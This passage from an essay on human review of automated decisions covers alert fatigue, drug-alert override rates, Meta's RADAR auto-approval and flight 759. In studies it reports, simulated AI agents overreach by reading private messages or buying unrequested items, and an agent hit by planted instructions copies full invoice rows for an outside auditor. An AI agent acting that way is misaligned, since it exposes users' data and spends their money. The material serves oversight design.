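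The study is small, and Slovic never published it as a full paper. Its design also makes a large gain in accuracy unlikely, because each handicapper received the variables he considered most useful first. Each handicapper considered the same race four times, with more information each time, so some of the rise in confidence may have come from repetition.

Other experiments, however, had similar results. The Center for the Study of Intelligence describes one in which 32 psychologists read a case file in four parts and answered 25 questions about the person's personality after each part. Their confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy hardly improved. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2013) reports three studies in which confidence increased more than accuracy as people received more information. It suggests that people do not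 account for the limits on how much information they can use. A payments reviewer with a crowded screen may similarly feel that a decision is well supported, even if they used very little of the information shown.

People also tend to be wrong about which information they used. The Center for the Study of Intelligence describes another experiment, in which stock market analysts predicted the price growth of 50 securities and then explained how they had weighted each factor. In this kind of study, a statistical model fitted to the analysts' decisions described their method better than their own explanations did. Experts overestimated the importance of minor factors and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. A reviewer may sincerely but mistakenly report checking everything, which is a good reason to look at logs too.

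### How people cut a large task down

John Payne's *Task Complexity and Contingent Processing in Decision Making* (1976) examined how people's search changes when there is more information to look at. Participants chose among two to 12 apartments at a time, each described by four to 12 attributes such as rent and noise. They had to uncover each piece of information separately, so Payne could record what they looked at. He also asked them to think aloud.

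People choosing between two apartments mostly made trade-offs, such as accepting a higher rent for a quieter street. When there were more, they quickly eliminated some based on a few attributes and examined only the rest closely. They could then reject an apartment for its high rent before looking at its good points. Psychologists call this a noncompensatory strategy, because a strength in one attribute cannot make up for a weakness in another.

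The change Payne reported depended mainly on the number of apartments. An approval request usually contains one option, the proposed payment, so a larger payment screen corresponds to more attributes rather than more apartments. The experiment is better evidence that people simplify when a task grows than it is for any particular number of fields. More than 30 years later, Peron (2007) argued in *The Effects of Task Demands and Cognitive Resources on Information Acquisition* that researchers had still not systematically tested the theory that grew out of this work. The theory holds that people choose strategies that take less effort as the demands of a decision exceed their mental resources. Peron also complained that the theory did not separate different sources of demand.

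Professionals also simplify their decisions. Mandeep Dhami, in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), analysed several hundred bail hearings in two London courts. Magistrates had to decide whether to release a defendant unconditionally or impose conditions or custody. They were supposed to consider many factors, including the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community.

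A very simple model predicted roughly nine in ten of the courts' bail decisions. In one court, it checked at most three cues in order: what the prosecution had asked for, what a previous court had decided and what the police had decided. It stopped at the first cue that pointed towards conditions or custody. It predicted decisions better than a model that weighed and added up many factors.

The three cues could predict magistrates' decisions even if magistrates considered all the facts carefully, since the prosecution may have based its request on the same facts. But all three cues were earlier decisions by other people. If magistrates relied only on these cues, the hearing added little independent scrutiny, just as a payments reviewer adds little by trusting the system's own summary.

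### Finding one fault and missing the next

Even a reviewer who finds a fault may stop too soon. Radiologists have long worried about "satisfaction of search", in which finding one abnormality makes a person more likely to miss a second. The name comes from an early explanation that radiologists feel satisfied and stop looking once they have found something.

In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990), Kevin Berbaum and colleagues added simulated lung nodules to chest X-rays that already contained other abnormalities. Radiologists became worse at detecting the original abnormalities.

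The effect has not replicated cleanly. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum and colleagues gave 64 digital chest X-rays to 20 radiologists, who read each one with and without an added nodule. The nodule did not change how well the radiologists could distinguish abnormal from normal, but it made them more reluctant to report other abnormalities, so they reported fewer of them. They spent just as long looking at the images with the nodule as without it, which counts against the idea that they stopped searching. When the researchers reanalysed their older studies, they found a similar reluctance.

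Mathias Fleck, Ehsan Samei and Stephen Mitroff found a version of the effect outside medicine in *Generalized "Satisfaction of Search"* (2010), among people searching for simple shapes on a screen. Its size depended on how common the easy targets were, how much time pressure people were under and how many targets they expected. So finding one thing can affect whether people report another, but the cause is uncertain.

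In the payments example, a request could have both a wrong tax code and a wrong bank account. The reviewer might correct the tax code and, having found one fault, approve the payment without noticing the other. If the workflow sends corrected requests straight to the bank, the money goes to the wrong account. The reading budget doesn't cover this case because it is based on one fault per request.

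### Is skimming a reasonable strategy?

One view is that competent people read selectively. Nobody can give equal attention to everything, and much of expertise is knowing where to look. *Expertise in Aviation* (Wickens and Dehais, 2019) reviews studies in which experienced pilots looked at each instrument more often than novices, but more briefly. In simulated failures, the more experienced pilots spent more time on the relevant instruments and made better decisions. In another study, pilots whose scanning was closer to an optimal model based on priorities were better at detecting possible conflicts with other aircraft.

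People who bet their own money seem to manage well too. Johnson, O'Brien and Sung examined bets on 16,344 horses in 1,671 races and concluded that bettors were skilled at using effective heuristics to simplify complicated, changing information. Supporters of this view can also cite the medical research in the CIA chapter, where students who said they aimed to collect information thoroughly made less accurate diagnoses than average. On this view, a reviewer who reads six well-chosen fields is doing the job properly, and requiring them to read all 40 would waste time.

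The opposing view is that selective reading misses the faults that review is meant to catch. After hundreds of sound payments, a reviewer expects the account number to be right, stops checking it, and approves a payment with a wrong one. Salience and value could still draw their attention to the field, but a wrong account number looks like a right one, and reviewers easily forget that the field matters when nothing goes wrong.

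Wickens and colleagues analyzed 25 flight-simulator studies of unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway. Pilots missed 32% of the events on average. They missed 50% of events outside the window when the event was the first surprise of the experiment, and 23% when they had already had one. For events on cockpit displays, they missed 41% in both cases.

The cockpit result does not fit well with the claim that people miss problems because they don't expect them, and it matters here because an instrument panel is more like a review screen than the view through a window is. The misses of outside events may also be partly due to something else, since many of the studies of first surprises used a navigation display that drew the pilots' eyes down into the cockpit. The analysis does show that trained people often miss unexpected problems, including problems on displays in front of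 them.

Much of the disagreement comes from the different tasks each side has in mind. In horse racing, many variables provide overlapping evidence. A handicapper who ignores a horse's last race can learn much the same thing from its recent form, so leaving out a few variables loses little information. In the payments example, the other 39 fields contain no sign that the account number is wrong, so a reviewer who skips it cannot catch the error by thinking harder about the rest.

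The CIA chapter draws a similar distinction. When analysts have clear rules for interpreting the facts, as when assessing whether a military division is ready for combat, accuracy depends mainly on having complete and correct data. When the rules are unclear, as in much political forecasting, accuracy depends more on how the analyst interprets the data. Checking an account number against a confirmed record has clear rules. The finding that extra information barely helps comes mostly from prediction and diagnosis, so it is a weak reason to skip fields like the account number.

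Feedback also affects how well reviewers learn which fields to check. Bettors find out within minutes whether they were right, and pilots see how the aircraft responds, but a payments reviewer may hear nothing for months. Experience can then teach the reviewer which fields usually look normal, but not which ones contain the faults. Learning what to check is even harder for people who supervise AI agents. *Calm Agent* (2026), which draws on the SEEV model, notes that the information relevant to a delegated task depends on the goal and can change while the agent is working. Users can't form a reliable habit of checking the same three fields if the important ones differ each time.

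A reviewer may sensibly skip the account number even when the company would be better off having it checked, because proper comparisons would take an hour a day and almost never turn anything up. Suppose a reviewer costs €30 an hour and a diverted payment loses the company €5,000. Reading the account number for 1.5 seconds costs just over one cent. If that were enough to catch a wrong number, the check would pay for itself even if only one payment in 400,000 were diverted. A proper comparison with a confirmed record might take 30 seconds and cost 25 cents, so it would pay for itself at one in 20,000. At almost any plausible fraud rate, the company loses money when reviewers skip this field.

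The same calculation supports skipping other fields. If a wrong due date costs the company €5 in late fees, a 1.5-second look pays for itself only if more than one date in 400 is wrong. Skimming is therefore reasonable for fields whose errors are cheap or very rare, and for those that repeat what another field shows, but not for a field like the account number, where an error is expensive and nothing else on the screen would reveal it.

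### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of fields on an approval screen while recording which ones reviewers read. The eye-tracking studies of doctors and pilots recorded where people looked but did not vary the number of fields. Slovic varied the number of items but measured people's predictions and confidence, not what they read. Payne varied the number of attributes and recorded which ones people examined, but the task was choosing an apartment, not reviewing an approval screen.

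*The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior of Bank Loan Officers* varied the number of loan applicants, the number of facts about each one, or both. The researchers used information boards to record which items the officers chose to look at, and asked them to think aloud. The officers were experienced professionals making the kind of decision they made at work, but they were comparing applicants, whereas a reviewer receives a finished proposal and has to notice what is wrong with it. A reviewer can approve such a proposal without reading anything, so the loan officers may have had more reason to read than a payments reviewer does.

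## Deciding which cases to send to a person

A payments reviewer who receives 12 requests a day can spend ten times as long on each as one who receives 120. Any benefit to the company depends on which 12 requests reach the reviewer and what happens to the other 108. Hospitals have faced a similar choice since at least 2000, when researchers were studying how doctors respond to software that interrupts them with drug warnings.

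### How a drug interaction alert works

An interaction alert warns a prescriber that two drugs may be harmful together. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes how these alerts worked at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. A prescriber entered one or more orders and signed them together. The software compared each new drug with the patient's existing ones, using a commercial database that grades interactions from mild to contraindicated. If an interaction reached the hospital's severity threshold, a window opened and the prescriber had to respond before continuing.

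The prescriber could click "Erase Order", which accepted the alert and cancelled the order, or "Override", which let the order through. A doctor who had decided to keep the drug and order an extra blood test clicked "Override", and so did a doctor who had not read the alert.

A single order could raise up to 18 alerts about interactions, allergies and duplicate prescriptions, all in the same font and colour. An interaction alert named only the categories of the two drugs, so the prescriber had to click again to see which drugs were involved.

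### Override rates

In a review of 44 studies, O'Sullivan and colleagues calculated a pooled override rate of 79.8% for interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Of the 44 studies, 25 reported how often prescribers accepted or overrode alerts. Override rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

An older override rate of about 90% is still cited. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) gives a rate of 90% to 95% in its introduction, but the rates in the 23 studies it reviews, which cover several kinds of drug alert, range from 46.2% to 96.2%. The lower recent figure does not show that prescribers have become more attentive, because the studies cover different hospitals and alerts.

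Researchers count overrides in different ways. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) compares two methods. Some researchers count only clicks in the alert window, so a doctor who dismisses a warning but lowers the dose ten minutes later is counted as overriding it. Others also search the patient's record for later changes that follow the advice. Three studies used both methods, and the second gave acceptance rates about twice as high. In one of them, acceptance was 18% by the first method and 47% by the second, so the override rate was 82% or 53% depending on the method.

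### How many overrides were appropriate

Neither method shows whether the prescriber was right. Researchers judge that by comparing the patient's record with clinical criteria they agreed on beforehand. Their results vary widely, even between hospitals with similar override rates.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts* includes two studies of intensive care units in 2016. In Wong and colleagues' study, prescribers overrode 91.9% of interaction alerts, and reviewers judged 82% of those overrides appropriate. In Rehr and colleagues' study, prescribers overrode about 87%, and reviewers judged none appropriate. Two further studies had override rates of about 60%, but one team judged 12% of the overrides appropriate and the other 68%. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with the share of inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to over 90%.

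Reviewers within a study usually agreed, so careless judging is unlikely to explain the differences between studies. But each team developed its own criteria, and hospitals switch on different alerts, which may explain some of them. Researchers will also count too many overrides as appropriate if they accept "will monitor", one of the most common reasons for an override, at face value. Hussain and colleagues cite a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where the prescriber had said they would do it.

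Allergy alerts are a clearer example of bad alerts. Reviewers judged between 63.4% and 100% of allergy overrides appropriate, and prescribers often explained that the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. Urging doctors to take allergy alerts more seriously would mostly mean asking them to change correct decisions.

Few studies follow what happens to patients. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review, found eight controlled studies in a search up to the end of 2024 and calls the effect of interaction checking on patients unproven. The evidence therefore shows that prescribers override most alerts, but not how much harm results.

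### Why a fairly accurate detector raises mostly false alarms

Software can be right about most requests and still be wrong about most of its alerts. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 payment requests are faulty, and that a detector flags 90% of the faulty requests and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Then:

faulty requests flagged = 10 × 0.90 = 9

sound requests flagged = 990 × 0.10 = 99

share of alerts that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 99) = 8.3%

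The reviewer receives 108 alerts, and 99 of them are false. A perfect reviewer would override those 99 and act on the other nine, for an override rate of 92%. That is higher than the pooled rate for drug interaction alerts, even though this reviewer has no alert fatigue. A reviewer who overrode every alert unread would miss all nine true alerts, but their override rate would be 100%, only eight points higher.

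Most alerts are false because faults are rare. There are 99 sound requests for every faulty one, so even a small error rate among the sound requests can produce more alerts than all the faults together. Making the detector more sensitive hardly helps. If it flagged 99% of faults, only about 9% of alerts would be real. Halving the share of sound requests it wrongly flags, to 5%, would instead make 15% of alerts real. For half the alerts to be real, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of sound requests.

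False alarms also affect how people respond to real ones. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, a tendency to respond to a signal about as often as it is correct. A reviewer who acted on a random 8.3% of these alerts would catch, on average, less than one of the nine flagged faults.

### Alerts that repeat

Some alerts are unnecessary because the prescriber has already answered them. In the New York clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, 31.8% of the typical clinician's drug alerts and 26.2% of their care reminders repeated one the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time.

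The study's other results favour cognitive overload over desensitization, but the repeated alerts are harder to interpret. Ancker and colleagues treat them as a sign of overload, because clinicians have to deal with each one even if they learn nothing from it. But a doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has no reason to decide again when the prescription comes up for renewal, and would override the repeat even if it were the only alert of the day.

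There is a good case for suppressing repeat alerts, because they make up nearly a third of a typical clinician's drug alerts and few of them change a decision. The software should raise an alert again if something relevant has changed, such as the dose or the patient's kidney function. In the payments example, a reviewer who has confirmed a supplier's new account number should not have to confirm it again for the next invoice unless the number changes.

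### Raising the threshold

Another way to reduce alerts is to require stronger evidence, or a more serious problem, before the software raises one, but it then misses more faults. The table shows three invented settings for a detector that checks 1,000 requests, 10 of them faulty.

| Setting | Faults flagged | Sound requests flagged | Share of alerts that are real | Faults never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
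| Loose | 9 | 99 | 8% | 1 |
| Middle | 8 | 30 | 21% | 2 |
| Strict | 6 | 10 | 38% | 4 |

If only flagged requests go to a person, the strict setting reduces the reviewer's work from 108 requests to 16, but it also flags three fewer faults. Whether it stops more faults overall depends on how much more attention the reviewer pays to the requests that remain. A reviewer who catches half of the flagged faults stops 4.5 on average with the loose setting and three with the strict one. To stop more than 4.5 with the strict setting, the reviewer would have to catch more than three quarters of the flagged faults.

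In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones, hoping that prescribers would accept more of the remaining interaction alerts and pay more attention to other kinds. The share of medication orders that raised at least one alert fell from 25.6% in the five months before the change to 16.0% in the five months after.

In orders that raised only one alert, which show how prescribers responded to each type, acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Acceptance of duplicate-prescription alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

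Even the small rise may not mean that prescribers changed their behaviour. They accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts (2.1%) before the change and 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) after it. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate alerts would have produced the same rise. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period.

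Other evidence gives more support to cutting alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. They also cite a review of patient records in which experts identified inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of non-critical alerts shown at the same time. This suggests that removing trivial alerts is most useful when they would otherwise appear in the same window as an important one.

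### Sorting alerts into tiers

A tiered system keeps the less serious alerts but makes them look or behave differently from the serious ones. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same interaction-checking service. One varied the display of alerts by severity and used hard stops, which prevent or severely hinder an override, for the most severe. The other did not distinguish alerts by severity. Across 71,350 alerts in 2004 and 2005, prescribers accepted 29% at the tiered site and 10% at the other.

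Prescribers at the tiered site accepted all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other site. This is weak evidence about their attention, because the hard stop left them no easy alternative. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence. Prescribers accepted 29% of them at the tiered site and 10% at the other. With only one hospital of each kind, differences in staff, patients or local habits could explain some of the gap.

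Hussain and colleagues reviewed 39 articles on drug-safety alerts and found no clear evidence that sorting alerts into tiers made prescribers more likely to accept them. They also found no clear evidence for shortcuts for common corrections, such as a button that lowers the dose, or for requiring a reason for each override. They excluded hard stops because they were studying what prescribers do when free to choose, so their review does not directly contradict the result for the most severe alerts.

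The overall acceptance rate may also be the wrong measure of a tiered system. A good system would lead prescribers to accept more of the serious alerts and spend less time on the trivial ones, which could leave the overall rate unchanged. A hospital needs separate figures for each tier to judge the system.

Hard stops prevent people from clicking past a problem, but they also prevent justified overrides. Hussain and colleagues note that some have stopped patients from getting potentially life-saving treatment in time. Delaying a payment usually does less harm, so a company could refuse to release any payment to a changed account until someone records whom they phoned at the supplier. It would have to limit this rule to changed accounts, because staff who had to do this for every payment would probably start filling in the box without making the call.

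### Sending alerts to someone else

In Hussain and colleagues' review, matching alerts to people's roles was the only change that appeared to raise acceptance. This usually meant sending some alerts to pharmacists, who read them and contact the doctor if a change seems necessary. The review suggests that doctors may respond better to tactful advice from a colleague than to a pop-up window, and that delegating the check leaves them more attention for other work.

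The evidence is thin, since only four of the 22 studies in this comparison sent alerts to pharmacists. Part of the gain may come from filtering, because a doctor hears only about the problems that the pharmacist considers worth a call. Filtering would still be useful, but the pharmacist has to deal with all the false alarms, and pharmacists dismiss most alerts too, with a 93% override rate at the children's hospital.

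Whether an alert comes at a good time can depend partly on the recipient's role. One participant interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and getting a prompt to update the resuscitation plan, which was not a priority at that moment. Someone responsible for those plans might welcome the same prompt. Similarly, the company could send changed bank details to the person who maintains its supplier records, because that person has the confirmed account numbers to hand and a payments reviewer would have to find them.

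### Letting low-risk cases pass without a person

Some requests may not need a reviewer at all. Review is worth its cost when:

chance of a fault × share of faults the reviewer catches × loss from a fault > cost of the review

Suppose a five-minute check costs €2.50 and a diverted payment loses the company €5,000. If the reviewer catches 80% of diverted payments, the check pays for itself when at least one payment in 1,600 is diverted. If the reviewer catches only 10%, at least one in 200 must be diverted. A company with inattentive reviewers therefore has less reason to send them low-risk payments, although it might do better to improve the review first.

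*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published example, a system called RADAR that approves some of Meta's code changes without a human reviewer. Over a year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and the amount of code in each change merged by a person roughly doubled. Reviewers could not keep up, and the share of changes they reviewed within 24 hours fell.

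Most AI-written changes have to pass three checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial-reporting controls, and changes from automated sources that Meta has not vetted.
2. A machine-learning model ranks changes by their risk of causing a production incident, such as an outage. Only the safest 20% or 50% qualify, depending on the source's record.
3. A language model reads the change. It must find only safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code, and give a confidence score of at least eight out of ten.

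Changes that fail any check go to a human reviewer, and the rest are merged after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. Meta also caps how many changes some sources can merge each day, which limits the damage if one of them starts producing bad code. It is stricter with changes written by people, of which only the safest 5% qualify by default.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers later reversed the changes it merged at a third of the rate for other changes, and those it merged caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate for others.

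These figures show that Meta could let a large number of changes through without many visible failures, but not that RADAR reviews code better than people do. Meta evaluated its own system and did not assign changes to it at random. RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause incidents, so those changes should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them.

A rough calculation suggests that selection alone could produce a large gap in incident rates. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 40% of incident-causing changes would then be among the 90% that were not flagged. A flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, even if reviewers treated both the same way. A stricter selection of safe changes could widen the gap further. A fairer test would send a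 random half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers.

The paper reports that RADAR reduces the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible as stated because a duration can't fall by more than 100%. The reported 35% reduction in median review time is at least plausible.

A company could apply the same approach to supplier payments. A payment might pass automatically if the company has paid the supplier before, the account number has been confirmed, and the amount is within the usual range. Every new or changed account would go to a person. The reviewer might then receive 12 requests a day instead of 120, and would check whether each account is genuine. But if the list of confirmed accounts contains a wrong number, the software will pay that account every time without review.

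### When users write the rules

At Meta, engineers decide which changes need a reviewer. People who use AI agents for email or travel may have to decide for themselves which actions need review. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested what happens when they do. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the agent's assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond those tasks, such as trying to read private messages or buy an airport lounge pass.

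Some participants approved or denied each of the 18 actions. For others, a language model allowed eight actions and asked about the remaining ten, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

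| | Asked about every action | Model chose what to ask | User wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Prompts about overreach per person | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts but let more overreach through. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of it than people who answered every prompt (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing the rules took time, so the total time they spent on permissions was not reliably lower.

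In the group that wrote rules, 148 overreach actions went ahead. Users approved 133 of these at a prompt from the agent, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

This happened partly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up. Another reason was that the categories described the type of action, such as spending money, and not whether the user had requested it. An airport ride that the user needed and a lounge pass that nobody had asked for both counted as spending. Participants still had to notice the difference themselves, just as people without rules did.

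Fatigue was probably not the main problem either. Eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes is a light load compared with a day of clinical alerts, so there may have been little fatigue to relieve. Results from the group with the model support this, because removing harmless prompts did not help its members recognise the harmful ones. Overreach made up 70% of the prompts they saw, compared with 39% for people who answered every prompt, but they approved slightly more of it.

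None of this explains why people who had written rules approved more overreach than the others. Selection could explain part of the difference, because some of the people most opposed to an action had already blocked it with a "never" rule and so never saw the prompt. But it cannot explain all of it, because even when the blocked actions are counted, 60% of overreach actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who answered every prompt. Perhaps participants felt that their rules had already protected them, or took a prompt as a sign that the system was working as they had asked, but Yan's data cannot show whether either explanation is right.

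The result itself also calls for caution, because nothing real was at stake. Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the people recruited before then showed a similar gap. Yan also decided what counted as overreach, and one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. But welcome actions don't explain every approval, since participants in the rules group approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreach actions that they had said, before the session, the agent should never take.

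Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so choosing "never" instead of "ask" would have blocked them without interfering with the assigned tasks. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". They could not know what the agent would try to do, so keeping the choice open may have seemed sensible. Yan suggests that before users settle on "ask", the interface should show them examples of actions that would trigger a prompt and estimate how often that would happen.

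## Choosing and arranging the fields

Sending a reviewer fewer requests does not help if the important line in each one is easy to miss. On the night of 7 July 2017, the pilots of Air Canada flight 759 nearly landed on a taxiway at San Francisco where four airliners were waiting to take off, even though the pilots had received a notice that could have prevented the mistake.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018), the Airbus A320 had clearance to land on runway 28R at San Francisco. The parallel runway, 28L, had closed for construction at 11 pm, about an hour earlier. The pilots had flown there recently and expected to see two lit runways side by side. Because 28L was dark, they mistook 28R for 28L, and the taxiway to the right of 28R for 28R itself. They abandoned the landing only when they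 were over the airport. The aircraft came down to about 60 feet before it began to climb, and nobody was hurt.

### The notice on page 8

Pilots learn about temporary hazards from short notices called NOTAMs. The one about the closed runway was on page 8 of the flight release, a 27-page package of route, weather and other information that the crew received before leaving Toronto. That was the second page of notices. Some of the notice's words were in bold, and a red label marked it as new, but the NTSB concluded that this did not convey how important the closure was. The investigators noted that people tend to remember the first and last items in a list better than those in the middle.

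The pilots had another chance to see the closure notice during the flight, when they requested the latest airport information. It arrived as 14 unbroken lines of capital letters, and the notice ran from the end of line 8 to the start of line 9.

It is unclear whether the pilots missed the notice or forgot it. About a week after the flight, the captain told investigators he had seen it in the flight release. The first officer said he had scanned the notices quickly and could not recall that one. About a month after the flight, the captain said he and the first officer had discussed the closure at the gate but had not considered it very important, because they were due to land before the runway closed. Neither remembered seeing it in the later message. The cockpit voice recording might have shown which, but the aircraft kept flying and the recorder overwrote it.

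If the captain's second account is right, a shorter package would not have solved the problem by itself. The flight was due to land at 11:03 pm, three minutes after the runway closed, and it left the gate half an hour late. The notice gave the hours of the closure, but the pilots had to compare them with their arrival time, and again when the flight was delayed. A line such as "Runway 28L will be closed when you land" would have made the comparison unnecessary.

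The crew missed another important line that night, in the text on the second page of the approach chart. The approach required them to enter a radio frequency by hand, which would have given them a backup check that they were lined up with the runway. No other approach in Air Canada's A320 database needed this step, so the pilots were not used to it. The first officer left it out and the captain did not notice.

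The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the pilots mistook the taxiway for the runway, which it traced to their ineffective review of the notices. It listed Air Canada's presentation of the information as a contributing factor, along with the missing frequency, poor coordination between the pilots, fatigue, and expectation bias, the tendency to see what one expects. The captain had been awake for more than 19 hours and the first officer for more than 12, and it was almost 3 am in Toronto. With so many causes, nobody can say whether the pilots would have found the right runway if the notice had been on page 1.

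The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, have human factors experts work out better ways to organise and prioritise flight information. It also recommended cockpit alerts for aircraft that are not lined up with a runway, and a more visible way of marking closed runways at night. The alerts and markings would help even a crew that had not read the notice.

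### Why notices accumulate

In a statement attached to the report, Bruce Landsberg, then vice chairman of the NTSB, argued that the authorities list every notice that could conceivably affect a flight because doing so protects regulators and airports from legal liability. When a pilot misses an important notice among dozens of irrelevant ones, he said, the pilot gets the blame. Another board member joined his statement, but it is not a finding of the Board.

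His explanation is plausible, because the people who add notices do not have to read them. An airport that leaves one out may have to answer for it after an accident. Adding one takes the airport almost no effort but gives every pilot slightly more to read. Approval screens can grow in the same way. The tax department asks for the tax code, the auditors ask for the batch number, and nobody wants to be responsible for removing a field that might matter one day. A company can counter this by putting one person in charge of the whole screen, to whom anyone who wants to add a field has to explain which error it would reveal.

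Reform of the notices has been slow. Landsberg wrote that the FAA had known about the unreadable codes and irrelevant notices for more than 15 years, and that a 2012 law had required it to act within a year. In 2025, the FAA began moving to a new computer system for distributing notices and planned to finish in 2026. Better software makes notices easier to sort and filter, but regulators and airlines still have to agree on which ones crews don't need.

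### Four versions of the same request

Flight 759 suggests that readers can miss a warning in a long document. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows, in an experiment with approval prompts for AI agents, that a short request can omit the warning.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. One document the agent reads contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice rows into a file. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this auditor, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file has an ordinary name. A reviewer who doesn't know where the file's contents came from has no reason to object.

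In the experiment, 80 participants each used one of four interfaces to approve or deny 12 requests, making 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests broke the user's rules.

- The bare prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact particulars, such as the file and the recipient.
- The full log added the user's original instruction and a list of everything the agent had done, in time order.
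- The organised version contained the same facts as the full log. The user's instruction came first, followed by the agent's history beside the exact action. Just above the buttons, a sentence explained that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It did not call this a violation, and reviewers could open the log entries behind it.

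| | Bare prompt | Detailed prompt | Full log | Organised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions correct | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points between the bare prompt and the organised version. Of those points, 22.5 came from adding information and 8.3 from organising it. The gain from organising is uncertain, as Hossain and colleagues' adjusted estimate is a fall of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. People also decided about five seconds faster with the organised version than with the full log, though the interval only just excludes zero.

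The full log added the agent's history and the user's original instruction at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one helped. This would be useful for designers to know, because an instruction may be one sentence long while a log can run to pages. If an agent proposes to send a file to someone the user has ruled out, the reviewer can catch it from the instruction alone. In the auditor example, the reviewer needs the history as well.

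These results are evidence against the view that shorter requests are better. People with the shortest prompt approved more than half of the forbidden actions, and in cases like the auditor's file, closer attention would not have helped them because the prompt left out the fact they needed. The experiment does not show that longer requests are better in general, because the researchers added information that bore on the decision and did not test requests that also contained 30 irrelevant fields.

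The conditions also favoured careful reading. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and half of the requests were malicious, so people had reason to look for problems. A payments reviewer who spent 38.6 seconds on each of 120 requests a day would need 77 minutes, compared with 33 minutes at the speed of the bare prompt, and might soon start to skip the log. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and they describe the results as exploratory.

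More information also led people to reject more sound requests. If the rates in the table held for 1,000 payments, 20 of them faulty, switching from the bare prompt to the organised version would stop about six more faulty payments but also hold up about 57 more sound ones. That is worthwhile if a bad payment costs €5,000 and a short phone call is enough to release a good one. It may not be worthwhile for an agent that has to stop work every time someone rejects a request.

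The organised version did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved seven of 30 such requests with the full log and seven of 30 with the organised version. The samples are small, but the reason may be that a single sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files. Hossain and colleagues suggest adding a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation in these cases.

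### What a summary can hide

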